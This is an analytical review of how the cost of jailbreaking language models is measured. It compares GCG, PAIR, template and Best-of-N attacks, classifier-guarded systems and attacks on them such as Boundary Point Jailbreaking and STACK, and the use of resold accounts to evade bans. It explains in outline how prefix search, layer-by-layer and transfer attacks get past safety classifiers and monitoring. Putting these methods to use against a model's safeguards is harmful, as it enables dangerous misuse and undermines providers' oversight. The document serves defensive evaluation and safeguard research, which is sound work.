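A risk-compute curve plots the share of requests broken so far (the "risk") against the average computing used per request. Suppose a test has ten requests and every attempt uses 10 TFLOPs. If four requests break on the first attempt, the first point on the curve is 40% risk at 10 TFLOPs. If two more break on the second attempt, the attacker has used 10 TFLOPs on each of the first four requests and 20 on each of the other six, so the second point is 60% risk at an average of 16 TFLOPs.

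The main summary figure is the average compute used when the risk first reaches 50%, which is 16 TFLOPs in this example. The average includes requests on which the attack hasn't succeeded, so it is not the compute needed for one success.

Ehghaghi and colleagues ran each attack for up to ten steps on 200 HarmBench requests, with ten random seeds. The table gives the TFLOPs needed to reach 50% risk on three sizes of Qwen2.5, with the success rate after ten steps in brackets.

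| Target | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 173.7 (81%) | 33.9 (97%) | 13.4 (98%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |

On the 7B model, GCG needed about 10 times as much computing as PAIR and 18 times as much as the templates, but succeeded on fewer requests. Moving from the 0.5B model to the 7B model increased the computing needed 20-fold for GCG and only 2.8-fold for the templates. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that a larger model is much better protected than a smaller one against gradient search such as GCG, but nearly as exposed to templates that need little computing.

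Some attacks never reach 50%, so the paper also reports average efficiency, the risk gained per TFLOP. On one version of the open model Tulu 3, both GCG and PAIR stayed below 50%, but PAIR's efficiency was seven times GCG's. (The formula printed for this measure gives the average height of the curve, which has no units, so the reported values must include a further division by computing.)

### How much of the total is the judge

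The reported compute totals don't fit the paper's description of the judge, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The paper puts the judge's average input at 1,800 to 2,200 tokens, which would take about 32 TFLOPs per verdict. That is more than the total compute reported for reaching 50% risk with templates on any of the three Qwen2.5 models. The paper also describes cutting the request to 1,000 characters and the reply to 1,500 before judging, which leaves far fewer than 1,800 tokens.

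The totals fit if the judge processed about 500 tokens per verdict, which takes 8 TFLOPs. One template attempt on the 0.5B model then takes 8.25 TFLOPs, close to the reported 8.2. An attempt on the 7B model takes 11.5 TFLOPs, so the reported 22.8 is about two attempts. GCG's total of 399.7 is also about two steps, as is PAIR's 38.9 if its attacker model handled around 550 tokens per rewrite. However, the formula gives around 210 TFLOPs for one GCG step on an 8B model, while GCG's total for the version of Tulu 3 with no safety training was only 59.3.

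If this reading is right, all three attacks reached 50% on Qwen2.5 7B after about the same number of steps, and the large gap between them comes almost entirely from the compute each step uses. Counting attempts would have made them look equal, which is a good argument for measuring compute. The reading would also make the reported 399.7 TFLOPs a poor guide to how much compute GCG needs against a model that resists. GCG starts from a row of 20 exclamation marks, and in the paper's own example it had changed only one of them by the second step, so Qwen2.5 7B must have been close to answering many of these requests anyway. The original GCG runs 500 steps with 512 candidates each, which comes to about 360,000 TFLOPs on a 7B model, 900 times the reported figure.

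Excluding the judge also changes the finding about target size. The judge uses about 97% of the compute in a template attempt on the 0.5B model, and it stays the same size when the target grows. Without it, compute rises 28-fold for both attacks, from 0.25 TFLOPs (one attempt) to 7 (two attempts) for the templates and from 13.4 to 374 for GCG. The difference between the original increases, 20-fold for GCG and 2.8-fold for the templates, therefore comes mostly from including the judge's fixed compute, which is a large share of the total for the templates and a small share for GCG. The success rates after ten steps are better evidence that a larger target helps more against GCG, since they fell by 26 points for GCG and by 5 for the templates.

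PAIR's judge also sees only the attacker's latest prompt and the reply, not the original request, so it can count a success when PAIR has drifted to a harmless topic. The paper's example of a PAIR success begins with a request for help downloading pirated files without getting caught and ends ten steps later with a guide to sharing open-source software, which the judge marked as unsafe. PAIR is probably more expensive than its figures in the table, though one example isn't enough to estimate by how much.

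### Safety training and cost

The same method can compare versions of one model. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Tulu 3 8B at four points in its training. These are the TFLOPs needed to reach 50% risk:

| Tulu 3 8B after | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | Never reached | Never reached | 52.4 |
| Training on preferred answers | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 |
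| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |

The model was hardest to break after fine-tuning on example answers, and each later training stage made it easier to break. Within ten attempts, template attacks succeeded on 50% of requests after this fine-tuning and on 90% after the last stage, which produces the version a developer would normally release. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained few adversarial prompts and that rewards for correct answers may have displaced careful refusal.

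Dedicated safety training gave mixed results. Qwen3 4B has a variant called SafeRL, which its developer trained to resist harmful requests written in ordinary language. PAIR needed 44.8 TFLOPs to reach 50% on SafeRL, up from 31.3 on the standard model, and template attacks needed 24.5, up from 21.2. GCG never reached 50% on the standard model but did so on SafeRL with 189 TFLOPs. The training may not have helped against GCG because it included nothing like GCG's gibberish suffixes, but that doesn't explain why SafeRL did worse than the standard model. On SafeRL, the compute needed for a template attack varied about fivefold between categories of harm.

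When the team repeated the experiment on JailbreakBench, the models came out in almost the same order and the totals for Qwen2.5 7B were similar (482.0 TFLOPs for GCG, 48.3 for PAIR and 23.2 for templates). This is a weaker check than it appears because the two benchmarks share some requests and the team used the same judge for both.

### Seconds and dollars

Earlier papers reported the time and money that attacks took. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* found that PAIR runs on Vicuna 13B took 34 seconds and cost 2.6 cents on average. They needed only an ordinary processor and 366 megabytes of memory, because the models ran elsewhere. In the same tests, GCG took 1.8 hours per request and used 72 gigabytes of memory on an A100, a data-centre GPU. If the GPU rents for $2 an hour, GCG costs $3.60 per request, about 140 times as much as PAIR.

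The FLOP formula agrees well with GCG's running time. A full run on a 13B model takes about 670,000 TFLOPs and 1.8 hours, which is about 100 TFLOPs a second, a realistic working speed for an A100. At that speed, the 399.7 TFLOPs that GCG needed on Qwen2.5 7B would take four seconds and cost about a fifth of a cent.

GPU time and FLOPs agree less closely across different attacks. Generating a reply one token at a time leaves much of a GPU idle, whereas GCG can score its candidates in batches. In Ehghaghi and colleagues' tests, running templates or PAIR on all 200 requests took half an hour to an hour of GPU time, while GCG took three to ten hours. That gap is much smaller than the 50-fold difference in computation per step.

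Hughes and colleagues report a cost of $8.66 for 100 Best-of-N attempts on GPT-4o, including GPT-4o's fees as the judge. They don't state whether this covers one request or all 159 in the test, but it almost certainly covers all of them. If it covered one, each attempt would cost nearly 9 cents, enough to buy several thousand tokens of output at 2024 prices, but most attempts produced a refusal and a short verdict. Across all 159 requests, the cost is about 5 cents per request tried and 11 cents per request on which the attack succeeded.

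Later successes are much more expensive. Going from 1,000 attempts to 10,000 raised the cost from $87 to $866, and the attack succeeded on about 23 more requests, at roughly $34 each.

Even the $8.66 is approximate. In the cost table, ten times as many attempts always cost ten times as much, even though the attack makes no more attempts on a request once it succeeds. Hughes and colleagues seem to have multiplied a flat rate by the number of attempts. If that rate is an average over a long run, in which most requests had already been broken, the first 100 attempts would have cost more than $8.66. Judging is again a large part of the cost, making up 95% of the total for cheap targets such as GPT-4o mini, so an attacker with a cheaper way to recognise success could cut the cost considerably.

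These figures can't be used to rank the attacks, because PAIR's is for a weak open model and Best-of-N's is for GPT-4o. They are also old. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), produced for the research organisation FAR.AI, priced attacks on the main models of July 2026. The team tested 1,000 random combinations of 67 known jailbreak techniques on requests about weapons and cyberattacks. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas.

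| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Average cost of finding one | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | About $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | About $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Unknown | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Unknown | 0 |

For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, Timm and colleagues could calculate only a minimum cost. They report that costs vary more than a hundredfold between models, far more than most differences between attacks on a single model. Their search also left out methods that adapt to the target's replies, such as PAIR, so a determined attacker might succeed at lower cost.

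Expert guidance raised the share of combinations that worked from 6% to 77% on Grok 4.5 and from 2% to 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A skilled attacker can therefore skip most of the trial and error, and neither FLOPs nor API fees measure that skill.

### What FLOPs leave out

For a closed model, the size N in the formula is usually secret. The customer pays per token, at a price that depends on the model, the provider's margin and whether the token is input or output. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) counts the input and output tokens of the attacker model, target and judge. For reasoning models, it also counts the hidden reasoning tokens that the provider's API reports, which can matter a lot if a model reasons at length before a one-line refusal.

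Attacks can rank differently by tokens used than by calls made. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), which reimplemented published attacks with their original settings, found that PAIR was effective but used many tokens, while ReNeLLM had competitive success rates with far fewer. He and colleagues found that ReNeLLM called its attacker model much more often than PAIR did. These findings can both be true because PAIR's attacker model processes the whole conversation again before each rewrite, so each call uses many tokens. The two papers also used different settings, which may explain part of the difference.

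FLOP counts also exclude work done beforehand. Boreiko and colleagues, who used the same kind of accounting in 2025, acknowledge that a list of ready-made jailbreaks would count as a zero-FLOP attack. They argue that this matters little in practice because providers soon patch prompts that circulate publicly. That is true of some prompts, but CodeAttack's 2024 templates still worked on most requests in He and colleagues' 2026 tests. The template attack in the FLOP comparison also relies on earlier work, since people wrote its disguises by hand and its 22.8 TFLOPs cover only their use.

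The same problem affects any per-request estimate, because someone who spends $58 on a universal jailbreak, or hours of GPU time on a GCG suffix that transfers, can use it on many requests.

### Is an expensive attack a failed attack?

Ehghaghi and colleagues borrow from computer security the idea of a work factor, the effort needed to break a system. They argue that making attacks take more effort could also protect a model, even if the attacks still work, because real attackers weigh the effort against what they gain. Boreiko and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They attacked Llama 2 7B behind two perplexity filters, one based on counts of word pairs and one on the model's own probabilities. Their random search succeeded on 62% of requests with either filter, but the median compute rose from about 52,000 TFLOPs with the first to 234,000 with the second. They regard the extra compute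 as a false sense of security.

Boreiko and colleagues have the better case at this level of compute. At 100 TFLOPs a second, the second filter increases the GPU time from nine minutes to 39, which would deter nobody who wanted the answer. The work-factor argument holds only if attacks take a lot of effort compared with the value of the answer, even after someone shares a working jailbreak. Unlike breaking a cryptographic key, which doesn't usually help with the next key, finding a universal jailbreak helps with other requests too.

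A FLOP count also leaves out the rate limits and bans that a provider can impose. GCG uses the most compute on Ehghaghi and colleagues' scale, but when it runs on an open surrogate, it exposes the attacker least to those limits and bans. Template attacks use the least compute, but every failed attempt reaches the provider.

### Discounting success by the number of calls

A proposal from October 2026 builds this exposure into the success rate. Menon and Cheng, in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), keep the usual verdict for each request but take something off for every extra call to the target:

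score = max(0, S − c × (K/N)²).

S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, K is the number of calls after the first, and N is the maximum allowed value of K. Menon and Cheng set c to 0.2, so a success on the first call scores 1 and a success that uses every allowed call scores 0.8. The average score over all requests is the cost-aware success rate, which they recommend reporting next to the ordinary success rate.

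They tested GCG with 250 steps, PAIR with 20, and a single persuasive rewrite based on misrepresentation, all on 100 JailbreakBench requests. (They dropped a few requests for which the rewriting failed.)

| Target | GCG, before and after discount | PAIR, before and after discount | Single rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 54.0%, 45.3% | 17.0%, 13.6% | 16.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.0%, 39.0% | 31.0%, 24.8% | 25.0% |
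| Zephyr 7B | 53.0%, 45.1% | 60.0%, 48.0% | 60.8% |

The discount removes PAIR's lead over the single rewrite on Vicuna and Mistral. But PAIR's discounted scores are exactly 80% of its ordinary ones on all three models, so every success received the maximum penalty. Menon and Cheng explain that PAIR used all 20 iterations in their experiments, although by their definition an attack stops once it succeeds. The discount therefore penalized a jailbreak that PAIR found on its second call as much as one it found on its last, so the discounted scores don't show how quickly PAIR worked.

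GCG's penalty is also hard to interpret for other reasons. GCG runs on the attacker's own copy of the model, where no provider can see it. Each step runs many candidates through the model but counts as one call. And because the penalty depends on the share of the budget used, the same number of calls is penalized less under a larger budget. Twenty extra calls lower PAIR's score by the full 20 points, while 20 extra steps lower GCG's by about a tenth of a point.

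The formula also scores every failure zero, whether it took one call or 250, even though a provider is most likely to notice a long run of refused requests. The penalty on successes is mild too, since none can lose more than a fifth of its value under Menon and Cheng's settings. By comparison, if each call carried an independent 1% risk of losing the account, an attacker would get through 20 calls 82% of the time and 100 calls only 37% of the time.

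He et al. report calls to the target and calls to the attacker model separately instead of choosing a penalty, so readers can apply whatever price or risk of a ban fits the attacker they have in mind. They used the two counts to design an attack that keeps both low, combining one rewrite that tones down the request with random typos and a code disguise. It succeeded on 85% of requests to GPT-5 within 20 target calls each, using about seven attacker calls on average.

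## Attacks on models guarded by classifiers

The low-call attack that He and colleagues designed worked on most of the requests they tested on GPT-5. Developers reserve their strongest protection for a narrower set of requests, especially those about biological and chemical weapons. When a safeguard classifier blocks one of these requests, the attacker learns very little, and the attempt leaves a flag on the account.

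### One bit per attempt

When a classifier blocks a request, the attacker learns only that it was blocked. PAIR therefore has no response text to use in revising its prompts, and attacks that use gradients or search over output probabilities have no score to optimize.

One bit is also the most an attempt can give. If a share p of attempts gets through, each attempt provides on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

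An attacker who sees only whether the classifier blocked each attempt learns an average of one bit per attempt when half of them get through. When one in 1,000 gets through, the average falls to 0.011 bits, so the attacker needs almost 90 attempts to learn as much. If the classifier blocks everything, the attacker can make a thousand changes to a prompt without finding out whether any of them helped.

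### The record of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have the longest public test record. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block. For example, it allows explanations of high-school chemistry but not help with purifying restricted chemicals. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write example requests and answers, some that the rules allow and some that they block. They translated and paraphrased the examples, rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, and trained two classifiers on the results. One classifier reads the prompt, and the other reads the reply as the model writes it and can stop it at any token.

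Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that, in an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. The paper also gives results from two tests in which Anthropic paid people to attack Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers. The first was an invited test of a stricter prototype, and the second was a week-long public demo in February 2025.

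| | Invited test | Public demo |
|---|---|---|
| Active participants | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated hours of attacks | Over 3,000 | About 3,700 |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 |
| Largest prize | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks found | 0 | 1 |

The prototype in the invited test refused too many harmless requests to be practical. One participant seemed to have beaten it, but Sharma and colleagues traced the success to a software error that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the reply. In the seven-day demo, four participants got answers to all eight questions, all in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline universal.

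The demo was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but on a live service it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and fix any weakness those users found. However, the 339 participants spent an average of about 11 hours each (3,700 in total), so the demo gives little information about what a skilled person could do in several months.

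*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later version that screens all traffic with a classifier that needs little compute and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. The system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got it to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would.

### Boundary Point Jailbreaking

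In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking (BPJ), an automated attack that had beaten both Anthropic's classifiers and the one OpenAI used to screen prompts to GPT-5. BPJ searches for a prefix that stops the classifier from flagging the harmful request that follows. The attacker sees only whether the system blocked each attempt.

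Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, ran the attack in November 2025 and tested the resulting text on questions about biological misuse that the search had not used.

| | Anthropic's classifiers (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | OpenAI's input classifier (GPT-5) |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Query costs | $330 | $210 |
| Average score without the attack | 0% | 0% |
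| Average score with the attack | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Best of 50 attempts per question | 39.9% | 94.3% |
| Average with basic follow-up prompting | 68% | Not reported |
| Best of 50 with follow-up prompting | 80.4% | Not reported |

The scores measure how many of the expected technical details appeared in an answer, so 68% is not the share of questions answered. The averages leave out attempts that returned nothing, so an attacker's average over all calls may be lower. The two companies' scores are not directly comparable because the questions differed and the attack on Claude had to get past a classifier on the reply as well as one on the prompt.

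Anthropic confirmed that, to its knowledge, BPJ was the first fully automated black-box attack to succeed against these classifiers. It also confirmed that the result would have counted as universal in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses.

Davies and colleagues also compared BPJ with random guessing on a simpler classifier, which they made by giving GPT-4.1 nano instructions to flag harmful requests. BPJ succeeded after about 25,000 to 30,000 queries. Random prefixes in the style of Best-of-N never did. (This was not quite the original Best-of-N, which garbles the request itself.)

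### What the $330 leaves out

The $330 covers only the queries, at a twentieth of a cent each. According to UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, the attack took months of research and development. A researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. At a salary of $100,000 a year, a month of a researcher's time costs about 25 times as much as the queries. Anyone working from the published paper alone would need longer, because Davies and colleagues withheld some details and released no code or attack strings.

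The accounts were exempt from bans. UK AISI says ordinary accounts would probably have been banned after so many flags. If a provider banned each account after 100 flags and half of the 660,000 queries were flagged, the attacker would need 3,300 accounts. Even at $1 each, these would cost ten times as much as the queries.

BPJ also attacks only the classifier, so "fully automated" describes only part of what the attacker needs. To stop Claude and GPT-5 themselves from refusing, the team added a simple jailbreak that a person had found. UK AISI considers such jailbreaks much easier to find than a way past the classifiers, which is plausible given how many attacks work on unguarded models.

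So BPJ took few resources to run but many to develop. The development effort matters less over time because an attacker only has to make it once. If a provider retrains its classifier, the attacker may have to run the search again but doesn't have to invent a new method.

The $330 cost of BPJ is not directly comparable to the 3,700 hours that participants spent on the demo. They attacked an earlier system that blocked questions about chemical weapons, while BPJ attacked a later one that blocked questions about biology. BPJ also made more than twice as many attempts as the 339 participants, who had about 300,000 chats with the model in total.

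### Breaking one layer at a time

A guarded model usually has several layers: a classifier on the prompt, the model's own training and a classifier on the reply. If each layer independently lets through one attempt in 100, a random attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of passing all three. But an attacker who can find a trick for each layer separately and combine them would need only about 300 attempts on average.

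In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on a system they built from open models. Qwen3 14B answered requests, and prompted Gemma 2 models served as the classifiers. The test requests had no plausible innocent purpose.

| Attack | What the attacker learns from the target | GPU time to prepare | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive rewriting | The reply or a block | Not reported | 0% |
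| STACK, staged | Which layer blocked each attempt | 507 hours | 71% |
| STACK, by transfer | Little, since the attacker prepares on a similar system | 15 hours | 33% |

At $2 an hour for an H100 GPU, preparing the two STACK attacks would cost about $1,000 and $30. The transfer version also needs only 40 calls to the target per request, so a provider would be much less likely to notice it.

The 71% comes from the best of four versions of the attack, and the classifiers were small open models. However, McKenzie and colleagues favoured the defence by setting the classifiers strictly enough to refuse 15% of harmless prompts, far more than most services could tolerate. They think the transfer attack would fail against a classifier that reads the reply as the model writes it, as Anthropic's does. But they report finding weaknesses in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking one component at a time,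 so the approach isn't limited to their own system.

The staged attack requires the attacker to know which layer blocked a request. In 2025, Claude Opus 4's API disclosed this, and an attacker could work it out for GPT-5 by comparing successive queries. McKenzie and colleagues advise providers to make all refusals look alike and to run every request through every layer, so that a quick refusal doesn't reveal which layer blocked it. They also advise against releasing models closely related to the classifiers, which attackers could use to develop transfer attacks.

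Hiding the source of a block disadvantages honest users. When a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. This notice helps a programmer whose harmless request set off the classifier, but an attacker can also use it to learn which layer to work on.

### Looking for patterns across requests

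Davies and colleagues doubt that better classifiers alone can stop BPJ, because each request looks like one more failed attempt, but hundreds of thousands of related failures are much easier to notice. They recommend supplementing the classifiers that judge individual requests with batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many requests. One simple form is banning an account after repeated flags. A more elaborate system could combine several sources of data and analyse them both immediately and afterwards. They also expect that some changes to how a provider screens single requests would make BPJ slower and harder.

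UK AISI told both companies about the attack at least six weeks before publishing it. Both replicated it with the institute's help and developed defences specific to BPJ. UK AISI doesn't describe those defences or report how well they work.

Some of this monitoring predates BPJ. In a 2025 safeguards plan, Anthropic combined real-time classifiers with more powerful offline ones that look for successful and attempted jailbreaks. Offline screening can use more compute because no user is waiting for it, but an attacker may already have the answer by the time it finds something. The provider has more time to detect BPJ than most attacks, because the search needs many queries before it produces anything useful.

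### Bans and resold access

Bans are less of a threat to an attacker who can replace accounts cheaply, and by late 2026 there was a large market for resold access. In September, the Chinese technology site IT之家, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that sellers were offering access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97% (*黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%*, 2026). It also reported that some sellers guarantee access and replace banned accounts at no extra charge.

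The accounts come from several sources. Chavanne (2026), in *Der Schwarzmarkt für KI-Zugänge floriert*, summarises a study by the security company Okta of data stolen from 5,871 computers in 162 countries. The data included thousands of login tokens that still worked and dozens of API keys. Other sellers create fake accounts to collect free credit, and Okta observed nearly 900 active users at one such service. Anthropic said in February 2026 that a single reseller network had run more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The Hacker News (2026) quotes the company as saying, "When one account is banned, a new one takes its place."

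These networks can also handle the volume that BPJ needs. Google reported in November 2026 that one attacker had used stolen keys to make more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours (cited in Heaton, 2026, *Someone will pay $60 a month for your AI key*). At that rate, BPJ's 660,000 queries would take less than 11 hours. With a limit of 50 calls a minute, they would take more than nine days on one account, but an attacker with many accounts could avoid the delay. Split across 20,000 accounts, the queries would come to 33 per account, which might not look unusual.

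A provider therefore has to compare requests across accounts as well as within them. This is harder when resellers spread their traffic across the provider's own API and third-party cloud platforms, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes. A reseller may also be unwilling to serve such an attacker, because the flags would make it lose accounts that its other customers share.

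None of these reports describes anyone using resold access to run BPJ. The activity Google investigated was mainly theft for resale, and *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. The reseller networks Anthropic described served companies that wanted to train their own models on Claude's answers. These cases are good evidence that a ban does little to deter an organised group, but it could still deter an amateur with only one account.

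### How hard current safeguards are to break

UK AISI's red team measures progress partly by how long it takes to break a model. *State of Jailbreaks*, a December talk (Davies, 2025), compared two models released six months apart. The first took about 10 minutes to break with a public attack, and the second took more than seven hours. Even so, the team had broken every model it had tried.

The time needed to jailbreak a model depended heavily on the subject of the request. On one model, getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, while other kinds of harmful request took about 10 minutes. Davies attributes the difference to targeted investment by the developers, since more capable models were only slightly harder to break. Davies calls hours a rough measure. They may understate the improvement, because the team was presumably gaining experience as the models got harder to break.

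More recent evidence also suggests that the best safeguards have improved. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding one with their methods, if one exists, would cost more than $14,000. This estimate isn't directly comparable to the $330 it cost to beat another model with BPJ, because it covers only their random search. They left out BPJ because it would have cost too much to run across so many requests.

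Three days after Fable 5's launch in June 2026, the US government put export controls on it and on Mythos 5, following a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models could do the same things, and calls the bypass a borderline case rather than access to the model's most dangerous abilities.

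The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless programming requests. At that point, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 but thought it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust.

### Which attacker to design for

Sharma and colleagues designed their classifiers mainly to stop non-experts, because they think AI could increase the danger from weapons most by helping people who lack the necessary skills. Non-experts can't tell a correct procedure from a wrong one, have questions at every stage and need specific instructions. A jailbreak is therefore useful to them only if it reliably gets detailed answers to nearly every question.

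Picking the best of 50 answers raised BPJ's GPT-5 score from 75.6% to 94.3%. The researchers picked using a checklist of correct details, which a novice wouldn't have, so the lower score better indicates what a novice would get.

Stricter screening also blocks more legitimate work. Fable 5 launched with a very broad biology classifier that did this, and Anthropic later rewrote the rules to allow more harmless uses, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. A provider that tried to stop every attack with classifiers alone would make the model much less useful to biologists and might still miss some.

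Anthropic applies similar reasoning in its 2026 draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. One of the scale's four criteria is discoverability, on which a technique scores zero if it takes months of specialist work to find. BPJ would score zero there if the scale covered biology. But Anthropic can raise the overall rating when a jailbreak has no near-term fix, and BPJ may not have one.

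Davies and colleagues argue for preparing for skilled and persistent attackers. Testing with weak attacks can give a provider false confidence, and they think sophisticated attackers are probably already exploring ideas like BPJ. McKenzie and colleagues accept that human testing can be a good guide to attacks of low to medium sophistication, but warn that a test with a time limit could "severely overestimate" a system's security. Both groups are concerned with catastrophic misuse, where a single successful attack could be enough.

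The case for preparing against skilled attackers is stronger because they can share what they find. A novice could paste the text that BPJ produces into a prompt, along with the jailbreak for the main model. Designing only for novices is enough only if the provider can find and block such a text before it spreads. The need for expertise is a better barrier when every request requires it, or when nobody who has it would share the result.

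A classifier can stop people who make a few dozen attempts, while monitoring and account checks deal with those who make many more, so it doesn't have to withstand 660,000 attempts by itself. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a 2026 report from the research organisation GovAI, proposes rating these safeguards together against different kinds of attacker. It notes that current evaluations mostly test the safeguards on the model and leave out access controls and monitoring after release. The BPJ experiments have the same gap because they used accounts exempt from bans, so they can't show how many queries an attacker could have made before the provider stopped the search.
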